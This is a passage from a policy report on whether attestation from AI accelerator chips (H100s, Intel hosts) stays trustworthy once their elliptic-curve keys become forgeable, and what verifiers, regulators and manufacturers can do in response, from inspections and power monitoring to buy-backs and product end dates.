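The newer chip does worse in every comparison because it will be in service longer. But its buyer, unlike the owner of the older chip, can choose a model with a post-quantum identity key and boot check if a manufacturer offers one in 2027, and would then have nothing to enrol later.

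If the break comes early, verifiers would have to finish enrolment within two years, and fitting existing chips with new secure processors would take two to three years, so it might not be finished in time. A late break leaves nine years, which should be enough for either. Most of the disagreement about whether attestation will expire is about B, and the public evidence does not settle it.

For a treaty about past training runs, L has to measure how long the parties may need the signed record, which could be years longer than any chip's service life. For example, a state might want to check in 2040 whether a model trained in 2027 stayed within an agreed limit. Logging the record's hash before the break would protect the record.

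### Whether the curve is the weakest point

A sceptic might say that physical attacks are a more immediate problem than weaknesses in elliptic curves. Attackers with physical access have repeatedly defeated leading companies' hardware security features, and Baker and colleagues call the companies' record mixed at best. If a determined state can already extract a key from a chip it holds, its treaty partners should not trust that chip's reports today, even if elliptic-curve cryptography is never broken.

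The objection is largely right for a single chip in the hands of a capable state, but less convincing for large numbers of chips. At $30,000 a chip, in line with Garrett's guess for a TPM, extracting keys from 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, and the attacker would have to get every chip into a laboratory. Breaking one shared key could be enough to compromise the whole product line. At the rumoured $100 million for a P-256 key, that would cost about as much as 3,300 extractions. Both prices are guesses, but only the cost of extraction rises with each additional chip.

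Physical attacks can also leave traces. Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can tell when somebody has tried to tamper with it. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. But someone who computes a private key from a public one never touches the chip, so its seals stay intact, and a verification scheme that depends on evidence of tampering has no defence against the attack.

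Remote forgery would also let a rival state frame a country that had kept the agreement. Today, a valid report that a data centre broke a training limit is strong evidence against whoever holds the chips, because hardly anyone else could have produced it. Once outsiders can compute the keys, the rival could forge such a report.

How much the curve matters therefore depends on the adversary. IAPS distinguishes between adversaries who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and those who don't care if anyone finds out. A state in the last group could refuse inspections, and attestation was never much use against it. Breaking the curve matters most for the second group, because it would let them cheat on a large scale without leaving marks on the hardware.

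### Several expiry dates

The expiry date of attestation on today's chips depends on which key a verifier relies on, which curve or algorithm the key uses, and who might want to forge its signatures.

| Adversary | What it could forge | Algorithm | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable state that holds the chip | That chip's reports | Any | Probably passed |
| A wealthy attacker with the rumoured algorithm | Reports from any number of Intel host processors | P-256 | Possibly passed |
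| The owner of the first large quantum computer | Identities or firmware for a whole product line | P-384 or RSA | About 2028 at the earliest, perhaps well into the 2030s |
| The owner of a fast quantum computer | Reports from every chip in a large fleet | P-384 | The same time or later |
| A smuggler without a state's resources | Reports from stolen or diverted chips | P-256 or P-384 | When a forgery costs less than it earns |

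The first forgeries that need no access to a chip are those based on P-256. If the rumours are right, a few organisations can already make them. Valsorda regards P-384 and RSA as a stopgap, so the later dates in the table only give verifiers more time.

The proposals would not fail in order of maturity. Training records from a protected environment on an Intel CPU could lose their value first because they depend on P-256, yet treaties would need these records most and have the least outside evidence to replace them. Location checks on H100s should last longer because they can use the GPU's own P-384 key, a register can force an attacker to break the keys one at a time, and inspectors can check in person. NVIDIA has not said which curve Blackwell's identity key uses, so outsiders cannot yet estimate when the location checks it plans to introduce on those chips would stop being reliable.

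## What governments and operators can do when attestation becomes forgeable

A chip still works after someone learns to forge its signature, and its owner may want to keep it for years. Governments and operators must then decide when to stop trusting its attestations and what to rely on instead. Browser makers faced the first decision in December 2026, when they announced plans to drop P-256 within days of the US government's warning.

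### The browsers' timetable for P-256

Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. From then on, its users will see a full-page warning when they visit a site whose certificate depends on such a key. The rule applies regardless of the certificate's age, but it exempts private authorities that an organisation has added to its own browsers. Google recommends replacing the keys with P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA keys, which meet the NSA's older standard. It gives "increased urgency" as its reason and names no weakness in the curve.

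Mozilla gave fuller reasons but a less definite plan. A German blog post, *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), quotes Mozilla cryptographers Dennis Jackson and John Schanck. Nobody had told them what the discoveries were, but they assumed "a substantial advance in classical cryptanalysis" of at least one common public-key system. They thought well-funded states could pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets. According to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), Mozilla had already begun moving away from the standard.

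Certificate authorities have to replace their keys before individual sites do, because a site cannot protect itself from an authority with a weak key. Suppose a bank moves its own key to P-384 while browsers still trust an authority with a P-256 key. An attacker who breaks the authority's key can issue a false certificate for the bank, and the bank's stronger key does not prevent this. Garrett thinks site owners can reasonably decide when to replace their own keys.

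Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, infers from this order that Google believes the attack is expensive. If it were cheap, he would have expected Chrome to block P-256 in every certificate. Google has warned that Chrome may still do so, with less notice.

Hurst gives three reasons why the web can make this change in about 15 weeks:

- Each browser maker decides which authorities to trust, so it can enforce a date.
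- No certificate issued today lasts more than 200 days, and most renew automatically. More than 99% of the affected certificates expire before the deadline.
- Every browser already accepts P-384 and RSA.

### Manufacturer roots first, device keys later

AI chips have few of these advantages. NVIDIA can set a cutoff date for its own verification service, but customers who run their own verifiers can ignore it. An identity certificate may last as long as the chip, and many chips can sign only with elliptic curves.

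The system that US phone companies use to sign caller ID is a closer comparison. Carriers can now get P-384 certificates, but a P-384 key can't produce the P-256 signatures that phone equipment requires on each call. Hurst points out that the stronger certificates don't help until every carrier's equipment supports a second signature algorithm. Similarly, a new manufacturer root doesn't help while the chip below it still signs with its old key.

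Even so, the browsers' order suits manufacturer roots. If verifiers drop a weak root and accept only a stronger one, an attacker can no longer forge identities for thousands of nonexistent chips by breaking a single key. Intel's P-256 root is the obvious place to start, provided Intel has a trustworthy record of its chips' public keys.

Hurst compares a device maker's firmware-signing boot key to an authority's key, because both sign for everything below them and last for years. By the browsers' reasoning, the boot key should be among the first to change. But where the boot ROM accepts only one algorithm, the manufacturer can make that change only in new chips.

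Device keys can usually be retired later than root keys, as websites' own keys can. But a website's owner has a reason to replace a key that could be forged, because a forgery would harm them. A data-centre owner who wants to deceive an inspector would benefit from a forgery, so the inspector should set the date for retiring the chips' old keys.

A regulator could safely exempt chips with older certificates only if their keys were already in an independent log. When Chrome dropped three DigiCert roots on 1 July 2026, certificates issued before that date stayed valid until they expired. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* explains that the roots broke a rule about separating different uses, so nobody suspected forgery. The P-256 rule has no exemption for older certificates, presumably because a forger could backdate a false one.

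### Official advice on equipment nobody can upgrade

The NSA singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust in its press release of 2 December because owners may be unable to update the algorithms after purchase. It told operators to plan for replacements and warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could create lasting weaknesses.

Some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta put it, and that warning applies to AI accelerators. NVIDIA's public documents describe no post-quantum boot check in any model, so a buyer who follows the NSA's advice may find nothing suitable.

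The NSA recommends monitoring for systems that nobody can upgrade. Operators can use it to find which chips still answer with elliptic-curve signatures, but not to distinguish a forged signature from a genuine one. Keenan Skelly, chief executive of Divergent Labs, told gHale that owners will have to replace equipment that can't be upgraded and that most have not budgeted for it. She advises asking every supplier for its post-quantum plans in writing.

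British advice is less urgent for ordinary users. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended "a measured approach" for most others, Otto reports. According to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, the NSA's advisory still permits 2,048-bit RSA in legacy systems, and eight large technology companies backed the US call to switch. If the biggest buyers of accelerators are among them, those buyers could make post-quantum boot checks a condition of their orders.

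### Six responses compared

| Response | What it restores | Main cost | Who has to cooperate | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace or buy back chips | Trustworthy reports, if the new chips have post-quantum keys and boot checks | Perhaps $40,000 per chip | The owner and a manufacturer with a suitable product | No suitable chip is on sale, or the owner keeps the old ones |
| Give reports less weight | A realistic view of what the reports prove | Extra checks of other kinds | Only the verifier | Nobody knows when forgery became possible |
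| Isolate chips on the network | Protection for data and models elsewhere | Less capacity for confidential work, slower connections | The operator | A dishonest owner goes around the barrier |
| Inspect, count and seal | Evidence of which chips are where | Inspectors' time, access to sensitive sites | The owner and the host government | Replicas, hidden rooms and undeclared sites |
| Monitor power and network traffic | Rough evidence of how hard the chips are working | Meters that the owner cannot alter | The owner, or its power and network suppliers | Different kinds of work look alike, and small sites blend in |
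| Set conditions on new sales | Trustworthy reports from future chips | Redesigned chips, slower deliveries | Manufacturers and regulators | Chips already sold are unaffected |

A replacement programme also has to deal with the old chips. If the owner resells them, they could end up somewhere with less oversight. A government can buy the old chips and destroy them, but it would be paying for hardware that still works.

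A verifier can give reports less weight gradually. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that an owner is cheating, and that honest owners always produce clean reports. If a cheat could forge a clean report with probability *f*, the chance that an owner with a clean report is cheating is

0.1*f* / (0.1*f* + 0.9).

| Chance that a cheat could forge the report | Chance of cheating after a clean report |
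|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even if a cheat had a 10% chance of forging an attestation report, a clean report would cut the inspector's suspicion to about a ninth of its earlier level. Once any cheat can forge a clean report, it is no longer evidence of compliance. In practice, the inspector has to guess the chance of forgery, which is higher for a wealthy state than for a smuggler.

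Isolation keeps valuable data away from chips that nobody can verify. A cloud company could use these chips only for public data, so an impostor would never receive customers' secrets. A government could also require a slow connection between a data centre and the outside world. Copying a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, over a link of 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days. But someone could carry the model out on a disk in minutes, so the slow link is useful only if guards also control what people take out of the building.

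Conditions on new sales could include a post-quantum boot check, enrolment of the chip's identity key before delivery, and a duty to report every resale. The NSA's purchasing rule for national security systems offers a partial model, but it doesn't cover commercial data centres.

### The two scenarios

Assume that all the chips in both cases are H100s and that attackers can already forge their reports.

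| Response | 100,000 chips in a declared data centre | 300 resold chips, location unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Replace or buy back | Works gradually, once suitable chips exist | Works only if the holder wants to sell |
| Give reports less weight | Works alongside other evidence | Works, by rejecting the chips' reports completely |
| Isolate on the network | Works if inspectors control the connections | Not possible directly, but suppliers can refuse service |
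| Inspect, count and seal | Works well for location | Fails until someone finds the chips |
| Monitor power and traffic | Works for large changes | Fails |
| Set conditions on new sales | Works as the owner replaces chips | Can only prevent future cases |

#### The declared data centre

The 100,000 GPUs fill 12,500 servers, at eight per server. If one inspector can count and seal a server in ten minutes, ten inspectors working eight hours a day would need about 26 days to cover the whole site.

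On later visits, inspectors can check a random sample. If the owner had removed 1,000 GPUs, inspectors who checked 300 random positions would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If only 100 were missing, they would have to check about 3,000 positions for the same chance.

Inspectors also have to recognise replicas, and they can no longer rely on the chips' signatures. They could disconnect a server from the network and give it a demanding calculation chosen on the spot. An empty case with copied labels would fail, and a slower chip would take too long. The test confirms that a server contains GPUs of roughly the right speed but does not identify the individual chips. Seals help inspectors keep track of individual chips, because a broken seal suggests that someone has swapped one.

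A seal on the case cannot stop the owner from loading forged firmware through the host computer. Inspectors would need other evidence of what the chips compute. They could rerun a random sample of the declared work on their own machines and compare the results. This can expose a false account of that work, but not work that the owner never declared.

Power meters can help detect undeclared work. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers. If the owner claimed that half the GPUs were idle while the site drew full power, a meter would show that the claim was false. But a 1% error in the reading would equal the power of 1,000 GPUs, so meters are poor at detecting small diversions.

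Replacing every GPU at once would cost about $4 billion at $40,000 each. If the owner normally keeps GPUs for six years, it already replaces about 16,700 a year. Requiring post-quantum keys and boot checks in all replacements would then add only the price difference between compliant and noncompliant chips. Replacing them all would take six years, during which inspectors would have to rely on physical checks for the remaining old chips.

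#### The resold chips

Three hundred H100s, which fit in 38 servers, would need more than 130 years to repeat Grok 4's training run at the efficiency assumed earlier. They could start running an already trained model much sooner, so regulators would mainly worry about who is using the chips and for what.

Inspectors have no building to visit, and power monitoring won't help them find one because the GPUs draw at most 210 kilowatts, about as much as a few hundred homes or a small factory. Investigators would have to start from sales records, customs data or informants.

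The easiest useful step is to list the missing chips by serial number and tell verifiers to reject every attestation report that uses their identities. An impostor could then no longer use those identities to pass an attestation check. Honest buyers who found their chips on the list could bring them in for inspection. A report that appears to reveal a missing chip's location might still be worth investigating, but a rival could have forged it to mislead the search.

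AI companies could also refuse to send encrypted models to any chip without an enrolled post-quantum key. This would make the missing chips less useful for proprietary models, but the holder could still run any model whose weights are public.

A buy-back offer would appeal most to owners with nothing to hide. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in 2023 earns about $50,000 after running costs over the last four years of a six-year life. Matching that for 300 chips would cost about $15 million, far less than most governments would spend on an international search. But a holder in a country where advanced chips are scarce could probably earn more by keeping them. The government would also have to test each chip before paying, to avoid buying replicas.

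### When to withdraw trust

Withdrawing trust early discards evidence that is still useful. If few adversaries can afford to forge a report, a clean one should still reassure an inspector. Early withdrawal also burdens honest owners, who would have to admit inspectors or buy new hardware because of an attack that nobody has used against them. A small company would find this harder than a large cloud provider.

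Withdrawing trust in attestation too late leaves verifiers relying on false reports. This can be worse than having no reports, because a verifier who sees a valid signature has less reason to send an inspector. Exemptions for old equipment can also last much longer than anyone intended. Google's *Moving Forward, Together* says they allow outdated practices to continue "effectively indefinitely". Chrome still trusts some certificates that use SHA-1, more than 20 years after cryptographers published the first serious attack on it.

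The right date to stop relying on attestation reports differs between verifiers because it depends on how much harm a false report would do. Let C be the yearly cost of giving up the reports, including the extra inspections, and H the harm if an adversary deceives the verifier for a year. A verifier should stop relying on the reports once the yearly chance of such a deception exceeds C/H. If extra inspections cost $10 million and a successful fraud would hide $400 million of smuggled GPUs, the threshold is 2.5%. A treaty verifier has far more to lose and should stop much earlier, while a company renting GPUs for routine work could reasonably continue.

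Nobody outside a secret attack can measure that chance, so verifiers will have to act on incomplete evidence, as the browser makers did. Google acted despite the burden on its own certificate authority. Hurst found that all nine of the authority's elliptic-curve intermediate certificates use P-256, so it has no existing chain on a larger curve to switch to. Replacing GPUs would be a much larger burden, so the browser makers' example is a good argument for retiring weak manufacturer roots quickly, which verifiers can do in software, but a weaker one for discarding every old chip as quickly.

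Testing a new rule before enforcing it can reduce the burden on honest owners. In an earlier case, before Chrome stopped trusting a certificate authority, Google let administrators simulate the change and see which sites would fail. It also let companies override the rule for their own internal networks. Chip verifiers could run the new rule for several months without enforcing it and tell owners which machines would fail. A company might keep an override for its own GPUs, but a regulator could not let the owner it was checking override the rule.

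### An end date for each product

Manufacturers could announce in advance when each product's reports will stop counting as proof. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* sets similar dates for the roots of web certificate authorities. A root created since April 2014 loses Mozilla's trust for websites 15 years after its creation, and older roots have fixed end dates. Mozilla strongly urges each authority to submit a replacement at least two years before the old root's end date, and it may change the schedule if attacks on the algorithms improve.

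Suppose NVIDIA announced that the H100's elliptic-curve reports should no longer be trusted after the end of 2031, six years after the latest known sales. With two years' notice, it would have to offer a replacement by the end of 2029, either a post-quantum identity for existing H100s or a new chip with one. NVIDIA would also have to say whether the H100 can accept such an identity, which it has not yet said.

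To choose the date, NVIDIA would need to know, and preferably publish, which algorithms the boot ROM accepts, which keys the whole product line shares and which code can access the device secret. Its verification service would have to start rejecting the old reports on the announced date, and customers who run their own verifiers would need an update that doesn't rely on the broken signature. NVIDIA would also need a procedure for bringing the date forward.

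The end date has to account for late buyers. A company that bought an H100 in 2028 would get only three years of accepted reports before the end of 2031, even if it planned to use the chip for six. The manufacturer could stop selling the model earlier, offer a discount or promise a trade-in. Without a trade-in promise, announcing an end date would probably lower the chip's price and resale value, which gives manufacturers a reason not to announce one. Regulators could remove that incentive by requiring an end date for every accelerator on sale.
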